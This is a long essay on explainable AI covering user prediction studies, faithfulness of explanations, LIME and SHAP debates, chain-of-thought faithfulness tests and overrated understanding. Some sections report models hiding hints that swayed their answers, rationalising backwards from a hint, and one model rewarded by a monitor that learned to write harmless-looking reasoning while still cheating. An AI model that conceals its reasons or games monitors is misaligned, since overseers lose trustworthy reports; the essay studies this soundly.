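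A year later, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which 3,800 participants used a model's estimates to predict the prices of New York apartments. The estimates were the same for everyone, but the model had either two or eight inputs, and people either saw how it calculated the price or didn't. Those who saw how the two-input model worked were better at predicting its estimates. But people who could see how a model worked were less able to notice and correct its serious mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

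Chen and colleagues applied counterfactual simulation to language models in 2023. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Chen and colleagues measured how often such expectations were correct for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The expectations were often wrong, and those based on explanations that seemed more plausible were no more accurate. The experiment had no condition without explanations, so it couldn't show whether the explanations helped readers predict the models' answers.

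### Predicting a language model from its own explanations

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) added the missing condition. They asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and collected its answers and self-explanations. Some explanations were reasoning the model wrote before answering, and others were justifications it wrote afterwards.

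Twenty-eight volunteers then predicted how a "robot" would answer a changed version of each question. In the first phase they saw the original question and the robot's answer, and in the second they also saw the robot's explanation. They were told to predict the robot's answer, not to give their own. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down how they made each prediction.

With explanations, their accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The results depended a good deal on how the experimenters had changed the question:

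| Source of the changed question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 wrote a new version | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 wrote a new version | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.3 wrote a new version | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Reversing an assumption | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Adding a relevant fact | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Replacing a key term | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Changing a word such as "all" to "some" | 0.82 | 0.84 |

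Random guessing would score about 0.5 because the questions were yes-or-no. The volunteers scored lower than that when the new question reversed an assumption, even with the explanation in front of them. The overall gain of 0.02 amounts to two more correct predictions in every hundred, and chance alone could produce a difference of that size with about 700 predictions in each phase. The explanations also always came in the second phase, so volunteers may have improved partly because they reconsidered their answers. Their confidence rose much more than their accuracy, and the accuracy figures don't justify that rise. This is one reason not to rely on people's own reports of how well they understand.

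The volunteers' notes give some idea of when explanations help. People did well when an explanation included a criterion they could apply to the new question. One explanation mentioned a US programme that gives free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used it to correctly predict the answer to a question about who is guaranteed lunch at school. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover, the volunteers had to guess. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. For example, after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer felt sure how the robot would judge police officers.

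GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are far more capable. Their explanations might be better guides to their behaviour, or their behaviour might be harder to predict. There seems to be no published trial of this kind with people and a newer model. Researchers have instead used models in place of people. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one language model read another's self-explanation and predicted its answer to a related question. The explanations improved these predictions for every model in the study, and they contained information that an outside observer lacked. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also estimates how useful explanations are to people without using human participants. It compares how well two copies of a model predict the original, one trained with explanations and one without.

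These results probably do not carry over to people. Hong and Roth also had two language models take their test. The average gain from explanations was about 0.15 for the stronger model and 0.3 for the weaker one, many times the gain for the volunteers. On the questions that both answered, the model acting as judge made the same prediction as the volunteers only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin flips. Self-explanations seem to contain information about how a model will behave, but there is little evidence so far that ordinary readers can extract it.

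### Is prediction the right test?

There are good reasons to test understanding by asking people to predict a system's output. Their answers can be checked against the actual output, so nobody has to judge how good an answer sounds. The same test works whether the system is explained with a rule, a bar chart or a conversation. And many people who deal with AI systems need to predict them, if only to notice when they behave unexpectedly.

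A person can predict an accurate system's output just by knowing the right answer, without understanding the system. Suppose a model that reads X-rays is right in 90 of 100 cases. A radiologist who is always right, but has never heard of the model, can give her own answers as predictions and match it in those 90 cases. Only predictions about the other ten can show whether a radiologist like her knows anything about the model.

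Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found this problem in tests where language models take the place of people. The models had to predict how a classifier would label texts, for instance whether it would label a short biography as a dentist's, a physician's or a surgeon's. The classifier got half the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true label would score 0.5. Yet on several sets of texts, predictors scored above 0.7 when given only a description of the task and the names of the labels. They must have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts were hard for both.

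Explanations changed these scores only slightly. One explanation associated "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "professor" and "faculty" as signs that someone was not a dentist. The predictors scored 0.712 with either. Hiding the names of the labels caused a different problem, because the highest-scoring "explanation" was then one that only revealed which name belonged to which label. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the system gets wrong, and checking whether an explanation that only leaks the labels would score highest. Including extra errors is just as useful in tests with people. In the loan example, an experimenter should include many well-paid applicants with large debts, because people who rely on common sense will expect a refusal.

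People can also make correct predictions without being able to explain them. In the Island Game, nobody wrote a good account of how to win in three moves, though they had found the right move 48 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the group, on the positions they had to write about. The grandmasters' case is similar, since even Schut and colleagues find it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept have in common. Being unable to explain a correct prediction matters more to a loan officer, who has to give Maria reasons, than to a chess player, who only has to win.

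The opposite can happen when a system is partly random. Suppose the lender draws lots for applicants who score between 20 and 25 and approves half of them. Someone who knows this understands the system completely but will still mispredict the outcome for half of those applicants. Language models have the same problem because their answers can vary from run to run. If a model answers yes to a question in 70 per cent of runs, nobody can predict a single run with more than 70 per cent accuracy. A person who wrongly believes that it always answers yes will predict its answers exactly as well as someone who knows the true proportion.

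A standard way to tell these two people apart is to ask each for the probability that the model will answer yes, then score it by the squared error, counting the outcome as 1 if the model answers yes and 0 otherwise. If the model answers yes 70% of the time, a person who says 0.7 has an average error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and a person who says 1 has an average error of 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. The person who understands the model better gets the lower score. Prediction can therefore still test understanding when a model's answers are random, as long as people are asked for probabilities.

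The objection about explaining is more serious, because even a refined prediction test can't show whether people can give reasons. Prediction is only one of the abilities that make up understanding, and the apartment experiments suggest that people can get better at it while getting worse at another, noticing mistakes. An experimenter who cares about that ability has to test it directly. Baskar and colleagues treat improved performance as only one of several signs that a person has understood a machine's explanation; another is being able to confirm or refute it. They describe a system that classified an X-ray as not showing Covid and listed its reasons. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation left out a cloudy area in the upper right lung that was consistent with the disease. He made no prediction about the system, but he had evidently understood its explanation well enough to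 see what was wrong with it.

### How rarely researchers test people

Most research on explainable AI includes no test with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on the subject, of which 253 used terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested an evaluation with people, such as "user experiment" or "human feedback". They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the 18,254, had tested an explanation method on people.

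The true share is probably higher. The count missed any paper that reported a user study without using one of those terms in its abstract, and many of the 18,254 papers may not have proposed a method that needed testing. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten such studies, the share would be only 7 per cent. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which had evaluated a method with users. The two figures differ so much mainly because the surveys covered different papers and used different counting methods. On either count, most explanations reach the public before anyone has checked that people understand them.

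Many of the existing tests are weak. In some of the 128 papers, the experimenters just asked people whether they found the system explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and an obviously bad one. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part. Among papers that tested nobody, some relied on the assumption that a short text in plain language must be clear to everyone.

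The groups are often small, too. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a 2025 survey, covers 121 user studies with 3 to 680 participants. The average was 95, and two-thirds of the studies had fewer than 100. Only 34 reported how much the participants knew about AI. In terms of Muggleton's definition, most of these studies describe the program P in detail but leave out an important fact about the group S, so a lender couldn't tell from them whether the results apply to people like Maria.

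## Must an explanation be true of the system?

Tests with people can show whether an explanation helps them, but not whether it is true. Suppose the lender told Maria that it had refused her loan because she had been in her job for only a year. She might well believe this, since lenders often care about steady work, but it would be false because the loan formula has no input for employment.

### Faithful or merely convincing

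In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The letter about Maria's job would be plausible but unfaithful. If the lender told her brother that his debt of 100 had made no difference to his score, that would be faithful, but he might suspect a mistake.

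Developers can produce plausible but unfaithful explanations without meaning to. For example, they might train a text generator to explain a model's outputs using explanations that people have written for similar cases. The generator learns what people tend to say about such cases, but nothing in its training connects this to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with convincing reasons for it, and assumes that the model used those reasons.

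"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" argues that nobody can check whether an explanation is faithful to how a model reached its output by judging the explanation's quality. A person who already knew how the model reached its output wouldn't need an explanation, and anyone else can only judge whether it sounds right. Better decisions don't prove faithfulness either. Suppose a system answers questions about a text and highlights the words it supposedly relied on, but in fact highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would be less convinced by answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

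Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models that developers call inherently interpretable. Many language-processing networks use attention, a mechanism that assigns weights to the input words. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation of which words mattered, but later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

### Removing inputs and planting the truth

People can't judge faithfulness by eye, so researchers usually measure it by computer. In a removal test, they take away the inputs that an explanation ranks as most important and see how much the output changes. If the explanation is faithful, the change should be large. They can also keep only those inputs and check that the output stays much the same.

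Most models can't run with a missing input, so a tester who removes one has to put something in its place. If we set Maria's debt to zero, her score rises to 28 and she gets the loan, so debt seems decisive. If we replace it with the average applicant's debt of 10, she scores 40 − 5 − 12 = 23 and the lender still refuses her, so debt seems not to matter. Removing part of an input can also create something unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with a grey square in the middle. The output may then change because the input is strange and not because the missing part was important.

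The alternative is to compare the explanation with a known truth. Researchers generate artificial data using a rule they chose for the right answer, train a model on the data, and check whether the explanation points to that rule. But the model may have learned something else. Suppose the invented applicants default whenever they have missed payments and never otherwise, and the same applicants, and no others, have large debts. A network could predict these defaults perfectly from debt alone. If it did, an explanation that pointed to debt would be faithful to the network and do well in a removal test, but it would fail the comparison with the known truth. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, note that the two approaches can disagree about the same explanation and that neither measures faithfulness directly.

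Some popular methods failed a simpler check. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced an image classifier's output. When they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, erasing what it had learned, some kinds of map barely changed. Those maps couldn't have reflected what the network had learned, even if they neatly outlined the object in the picture.

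Jacovi and Goldberg expect nearly every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation that is simpler than the model has to lose information. They think it unproductive to keep showing this with counterexamples. They would rather researchers measure how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs, so that people know when it is faithful enough to use.

### The rationalisation objection

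Some critics think that post hoc explanations by their nature cannot produce understanding. They usually criticize LIME, the feature attribution method that helped people in Hase and Bansal's tests. To explain why a neural network refused an application, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, has the network classify each one, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. It then presents the weights of this sum as the explanation.

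In 2021 Boris Babic and colleagues called such explanations "fool's gold". They argued that people who receive them get only rationalisations, which leave them with a false impression of understanding. Fleisher restates the objection as an argument:

1. A post hoc explanation consists of a model that doesn't compute the same function as the black box.
2. This model is imperfectly faithful, meaning that it sometimes gives a different output.
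3. If an explanation has both of these faults, it probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So post hoc explanations don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

He accepts the first two premises, because a weighted sum works nothing like a deep network and can't copy it perfectly. He rejects the third because scientists learn a great deal from models with the same two faults.

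The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as tiny spheres that don't attract one another. No such molecules exist, and the law's predictions are poor at high pressure. A more accurate equation exists, but people who learn the simple law still understand something about gases. Biologists make even less realistic assumptions to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which removes the effects of chance and sex and makes it easier to see how sharing pays off in the long run.

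Fleisher argues that LIME's inaccuracies can be useful in the same way. They make the explanation simple enough to follow, and they set the influence of minor inputs to zero, which shows people what they can ignore. They also draw attention to the patterns people care about among the many in a network. In one demonstration, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a flaw the developers could recognise without a complete account of the network.

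### When a false model helps

If Fleisher is right, people can understand something by means of a falsehood. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules don't interact, but a physicist can use it without believing this. She believes, correctly, that their interactions make hardly any difference under the conditions she is studying. Someone who took the law literally and applied it to a highly compressed gas would be mistaken, and a person who gets a LIME chart from a lender may make the same kind of mistake by taking the chart literally.

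Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone isn't a fault, but says Fleisher shows only that methods like LIME are meant to produce good idealisations, not that they do. Her example of a failure is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, its developers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. The model overstated the farms' share of the pollution, and the assumption was later dropped.

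On the theory of idealisation that Sullivan borrows from Strevens, a model may distort only what makes no difference to the result. She suggests two ways to test this:

- **Mapping:** the simple model gives the same output as the black box for every input.
- **Elimination:** if we remove any of the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant, the black box still makes the same decision.

Existing methods don't do well by these standards. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method agreed with the black box in only about 85 per cent of cases. Other researchers built classifiers that hid their most important input from both LIME and SHAP. Sullivan knows of no experiment that has run the elimination test. Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP can disagree about which input mattered most, and that successful uses may currently be rare.

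### Brief reasons that predict

*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) defends incomplete explanations by comparing machines with people. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, perhaps that tall buildings would spoil the local parks. They can judge the decision by these, and they don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains. In Zerilli's view, the detail in a complete account of a network would obscure the reason for its decision.

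Zerilli instead asks that an explanation be short enough to use and that it let people predict the system's outputs at least as well as human decision-makers' stated reasons let people predict their decisions. Such an explanation is often enough for someone who knows the field to assess whether a decision was justified. He makes exceptions for malfunctions and for reasons that nobody can make sense of. For example, one system associated asthma with a better chance of recovering from pneumonia, apparently because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. A doctor who learned only that asthma had improved a patient's score couldn't tell whether to rely on the score.

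His standard may still be too easy to meet. He discusses a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. He says an explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading, but valuable as long as it predicted the scores accurately. Suppose that people in Maria's neighbourhood miss more payments than others. "The lender refused you because of your address" might predict many of the lender's decisions there, but if Maria moved, her score would stay at 18. An explanation that someone will act on has to predict what happens when an input changes, as well as which factors and decisions usually occur together.

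### A formula without the exception

We can test these defences on the loan model. Suppose the lender publishes its formula but leaves out the exception for incomes above 60, so that readers think debt counts against everyone. Maria can calculate her score of 18 correctly and work out what would happen if she paid off her debt or earned 10 more. All her answers will be right unless she imagines an income above 60. For Fleisher, the omission is a harmless idealisation, because the exception makes no difference to her case. For Zerilli, the formula is brief and predicts well. But if her brother uses it, he will expect a refusal, because it leaves out the exception that got him the loan.

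Sullivan's mapping test reveals this error once the tester tries well-paid people with large debts. The elimination test misses it because the formula treats none of its three inputs as irrelevant. There is nothing to remove, so the formula passes even for the brother. This supports Sullivan's suggestion that an explanation may have to pass both tests.

The lender could easily make the formula true by adding "for incomes of 60 or less", because it knows where the exception starts. Physicists likewise know roughly when the gas law stops working. When LIME explains a neural network's output, its weights hold only near the case explained, and the reader may not know how near. Fleisher's comparison with science is weakest here, though better methods might show where the weights stop holding.

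How accurate an explanation must be also depends on what the reader wants to know. If Maria asks how to get a loan, the formula without the exception is good enough. But it would mislead her if she asked whether the lender treats rich and poor applicants alike, because the answer depends on the exception. So an explanation doesn't have to be true in every respect for people to understand the system, but it must be true about whatever affects the answers to the questions they will use it for.

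### How much error people can tolerate

Baer and colleagues tested how an explanation's accuracy affects people's ability to predict a system. They needed to know exactly how accurate each explanation was, so they simulated the AI. It sorted jagged curves into two classes. Curves in class A had an extra peak at a random place, and curves in class B had an extra valley. The curves also had many other peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't easily tell which one determined the class.

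The explanation was a coloured heatmap over the part of the curve that the AI supposedly used. It showed people where to look but not what to look for, so it didn't give away the answer. The 200 participants, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, practised on 20 curves and learned the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. For one group the heatmap covered exactly the right part of the curve. For the others the researchers shifted it sideways, so only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it was in the right place.

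| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | People who named the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | .690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | 2 of 48 |

People with heatmaps that were 70 or 55 per cent correct did significantly worse than those with fully correct ones, getting about three fewer answers right out of 20. Going from 70 to 55 per cent made no meaningful difference. The result for 85 per cent was inconclusive, since the data fit anything from no loss to a loss of nearly three answers in 20. Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent. People's accuracy may also have stopped falling because it was already close to the .5 that guessing would give.

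The averages don't show how much individual scores differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many of the others did little better than guess. With heatmaps that were 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Errors in the explanation mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the answers.

These percentages don't carry over directly to other explanations. "70 per cent correct" means that every heatmap was somewhat out of place, not that seven out of ten were perfect. A shifted heatmap may cover one side of a peak, where the curve is rising or falling, and some people formed a coherent but wrong idea of the rule, that the AI was looking at trends. Explanations that were usually perfect and occasionally absurd might affect people differently. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it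 can't show whether the poor heatmaps misled people or just failed to help.

People who could predict the AI couldn't always explain it. Of the 23 people who did well with correct heatmaps, 12 named the rule, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to recognise the right shapes but struggled to put such abstract curves into words. Other people named the rule but predicted poorly. With heatmaps that were 85 per cent correct, nine of the 17 people who named the rule got fewer than 16 answers right.

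### Planting a hint

When a language model explains its own answer, there is usually no known rule to check the explanation against. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and many researchers treat it as one. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on such reasoning. In 21.7 per cent of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the text being a faithful account.

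To test whether a model's account of its reasoning is faithful, researchers often plant a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an addition such as "the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

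Barez and colleagues describe a contrasting case, also from Anthropic, in which a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation of several steps that arrived at 4. When researchers examined its internal computations, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because this would lead to 4.

Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge that a hint changed their answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint, and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. The rate was lowest, at 35.5 per cent, for hints that appealed to consistency. It was 53.9 per cent for hints that invited the model to agree with the user. A DeepSeek model had the highest rate, so there has probably been some progress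 since R1. But the rates also depend on the test. Barez and colleagues cite a different experiment in which R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time.

Young's results don't cover the leading closed models. Several companies show only a summary of these models' reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether the model or the summary left something out. Recent Claude models also follow wrong hints less often than earlier ones, which leaves fewer cases to examine.

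A low rate shows that the reasoning text omits something important, but a high rate doesn't show that the rest of it is faithful. Barez and colleagues therefore set further conditions. The answer must depend on the written steps, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the result, and the text must include all the important causes of the answer. In one of their examples, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the change. The final answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the written steps.

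Following Fleisher, they accept an idealised account, so the text can omit some computations as long as it includes what made the difference. For example, a model may leave out how it recognised the word "triangle", but it must mention the hint that changed its answer.

Even this may be hard to achieve, because a network computes many things at once, while a text presents one step at a time. To divide 24 by 3, a model may recall the answer, recognise a line of the multiplication table and calculate the result in parallel. Its explanation will probably mention only one of these. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that many leading models solve more arithmetic problems when meaningless filler is added before the answer, so some useful computation never appears in words. On harder problems, the written steps are more likely to matter, because the model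 needs them to reach the answer.

### Can people follow the reasoning?

A faithful text helps only those who read and understand it. Most users read the answer and may never open the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two because a model can mention an influence in its reasoning and leave it out of the answer. The reasoning can also be very long. If an assistant wrote 10,000 words before advising Maria on her application, she would need about 40 minutes to read them, and she still might not know which of the abandoned attempts and corrections mattered.

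There seems to be little direct evidence on how well people without technical training follow such texts. Hong and Roth gave volunteers much shorter explanations, which hardly improved their predictions. Even when the writing is fluent, readers can't tell from the text alone whether it is faithful to the system.

Developers could train models to write reasoning that is easier to read, but rewarding text because users find it clear and sensible might make it more plausible and less faithful. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking text while it continued to cheat at its tasks. It might be safer to leave the original reasoning alone and write a separate summary that someone can check against it.

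### Findings from inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which computations inside a network produce its outputs. They can test a proposed explanation by changing or switching off parts of the network and seeing whether the output changes as expected. In one study that Barez and colleagues describe, Anthropic's researchers looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some parts of the network worked like a lookup table, responding when a number near 36 was added to a number near 60, and others calculated more exactly. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

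The researchers' account is more faithful than the model's, but not useful to everyone. Suppose the lender uses a neural network, and an engineer discovers that units 12, 57 and 81 in the second layer together took 9 points off Maria's score. When the engineer switches them off, the 9 points come back. The finding is true of the network, but Maria can't do anything with it. She doesn't know what makes those units respond, whether they responded to a mistake in her file, or what she could change to get a different result.

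Fleisher thinks lay people wouldn't learn much from the workings of single units, even if they could follow them. They want to know which factors led to the decision and how it could have gone differently. The engineer could tell Maria that the units respond to a large debt relative to income. But someone has to check this new explanation too, because the same units might also respond to something else.

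*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a paper on explaining how a system detects fake reviews, describes the same dilemma. Explanations designed only to be faithful may be unusable, while those designed only for people may have little to do with what the model did. Simpler networks might ease the dilemma. Researchers have trained language models in which most weights are zero, and found that the parts responsible for a task were easier to identify. Barez and colleagues say that such models would need to be much larger than ordinary ones to perform as well, which is currently impractical.

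Lay people can still benefit from research they don't understand, just as patients benefit from lab tests that only their doctors can read. Nobody could have told from Haiku's description alone that it left out part of its method. The lender's engineers could likewise check the reasons in Maria's letter against the network before sending it, and she would only need to understand the letter.

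## Misreading explanations and overrating one's understanding

Suppose the lender's engineers have checked Maria's letter and every figure in it is right. She may still think she understands the lender's model when she understands only her own score. She may also draw a conclusion that the letter doesn't support, for example about how the lender will treat her brother. People often make both errors together, but they can make either one alone. An applicant who admits he has no idea how the model works, but assumes that debt counts against everyone, has misread the letter without overrating his understanding. An applicant who reads every line correctly and concludes nothing further still overrates her understanding if she feels she has mastered the model.

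### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people think they understand everyday devices better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.
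3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of these things worked.
4. For each of the four, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to give an explanation. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as capital cities), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta), so it isn't just general overconfidence. Later researchers found it in children and experts, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may have it about their own subjects.

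*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists four likely reasons why people overrate their understanding. People overestimate how well they remember what they have seen. If they can name a device's parts, they assume they know how the parts work. They can't easily tell what a complete explanation would contain, although they can tell when they have named a country's capital. And most people rarely practise explaining complicated things. A list of attributions gives Maria the names of the model's inputs and a number for each, which could easily feel like knowing how the model works.

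To find out whether the illusion carries over to AI, Chromik and colleagues had people play private lenders on an invented lending site, where an AI predicted each borrower's risk of default. The AI was a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, and it used seven facts about each borrower. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time in a spreadsheet, with red and blue shading for how far each fact had raised or lowered the risk, according to SHAP. They could call up more requests and try out made-up borrowers. Forty people took part by video with a moderator, and 107 took part online by themselves. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage:

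| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing predictions without explanations | (no such stage) | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting its output for new cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated group answered an average of 2.85 of the 8 questions on the prediction test correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. By the end, 63 per cent of the moderated group and 72 per cent of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring the explanations. The online group's final rating was also lower than its rating before seeing any explanations.

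Six participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest what went wrong. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed that another fact, such as gender, also mattered. Others assumed that having more dependants would always change the risk in the same direction.

Some of the final drop in ratings may be due to discouragement. The test was hard, and online participants tended to lower their ratings even after getting five of the eight questions right. No group took the test without explanations, so the experiment doesn't measure how much people learned from them. But people did rate their understanding higher right after an explanation than they did a few minutes later.

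### Is the illusion harmful, and does explaining cure it?

Overrating one's understanding may often do no harm. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) acknowledges that lay people's understanding is coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and that most people overestimate it. Keil adds that scientists may not be so different, but that science still works because they learn to draw on what other people understand. Likewise, Maria can manage with a vague idea of the model if an auditor understands it better.

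*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests a milder reading of the illusion. Someone who is trying to pair a phone with a speaker and asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, people who rate their understanding of zippers highly may be correctly answering an easier question, whether they can use one. And since scientific explanations are always incomplete, as Heck (2026) notes in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, people with a gap in their understanding have an illusion only if they don't realise that there may be a gap.

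This defence works as long as people leave what they don't understand to someone who does. A loan officer who thinks she understands the model won't ask the developers about a high earner whose score looks odd. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that the problem may grow as answers become easier to get, because people may mistake what they could ask an AI for what they already know.

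The best-known way to correct people who overrate their understanding is to ask them to explain what they think they understand. This worked on Rozenblit and Keil's participants, and Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reports that explaining one thing can also expose people's shallow understanding of unrelated things. The evidence for AI is mixed. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, 48 per cent of the moderated group lowered their ratings of their own understanding after writing an explanation, compared with only 25 per cent of the online group, whose average rating barely changed. The moderated group spent 10.9 minutes writing and the online group 6.7, so the effect may depend on how much effort people make.

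Predicting the AI's output didn't make people more modest about their understanding either. The moderated group's average rating rose slightly during the test, while they were getting about five in eight questions wrong. Ratings fell in both groups only when people saw the results. A person who lowers her rating has learned that she doesn't understand the model, which is useful, but she doesn't yet understand it any better.

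### Why ratings are weak evidence

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking users how much they agree with statements such as "this explanation is easy to understand". The answers are useful, since a person who finds a letter baffling may not finish it, but they don't measure well what people have understood. Users usually give these ratings right after an explanation, when learners seem especially likely to overestimate their understanding, according to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*. To rate her understanding accurately, Maria would have to know how much there is to understand, including an exception for high earners that she has never heard of. Confidence can also rise with little improvement in performance, as it did among Hong and Roth's volunteers.

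A recent example is *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), in which 128 people saw charts and heatmaps explaining seven AI systems that predicted, for example, credit risk, heart attacks and defects in circuit boards. Each person saw every picture once alone and once with a text explanation written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a 5-point scale, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01.

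Truss and colleagues did not test comprehension. Apart from ratings and written comments, they measured only how long people spent on each page. People spent about 5 per cent longer on pages with a text, a difference that could be due to chance, even though the texts could be long (the one about circuit boards, for example, ran to about 200 words). Either people read quickly or they spent less time on the picture.

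The circuit board text also included the finding that heatmaps had raised human inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. That is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain how the model works. Perceived understanding rose more for this system than for any of the other six.

Nearly all of the rise in trust went along with the rise in perceived understanding. People may have trusted the systems more because they understood them better, but a text that merely sounded sensible could also have raised both ratings, which the same people gave on the same pages. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in perceived understanding may be an illusion, and recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks when the stakes are high.

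### Conclusions that an explanation doesn't support

A comprehension test can still miss a misreading if the test covers only what the explanation states. Explanatory scope is the set of conclusions an explanation supports. Maria can conclude from her attributions that her missed payments lowered her score more than her debt did, compared with the average applicant. She can't conclude anything about other people, or about what would happen if she changed something.

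Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, call an explanation leaky when readers need to know something it hides, such as how the method behind it works, to tell whether a conclusion follows. They adapt the term from software engineering, where programmers hide complicated inner workings behind simple commands, but users sometimes need to know about those workings anyway. An explanation that is adequate for one question can still be leaky for another.

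Maria's prediction about her brother would go beyond what her letter covers. She would expect his income of 70 and debt of 100 to give him a score of 20 and a refusal, but the model gives him 70 and approves the loan. The letter is accurate and so is her arithmetic, but she assumes that debt lowers everyone's score at the same rate as it lowered hers. She could go on believing this for years, because it is true of everyone with an income of 60 or less. For instance, an applicant with an income of 55, a debt of 60 and no missed payments scores 55 − 30 = 25 and gets the loan, as she would predict.

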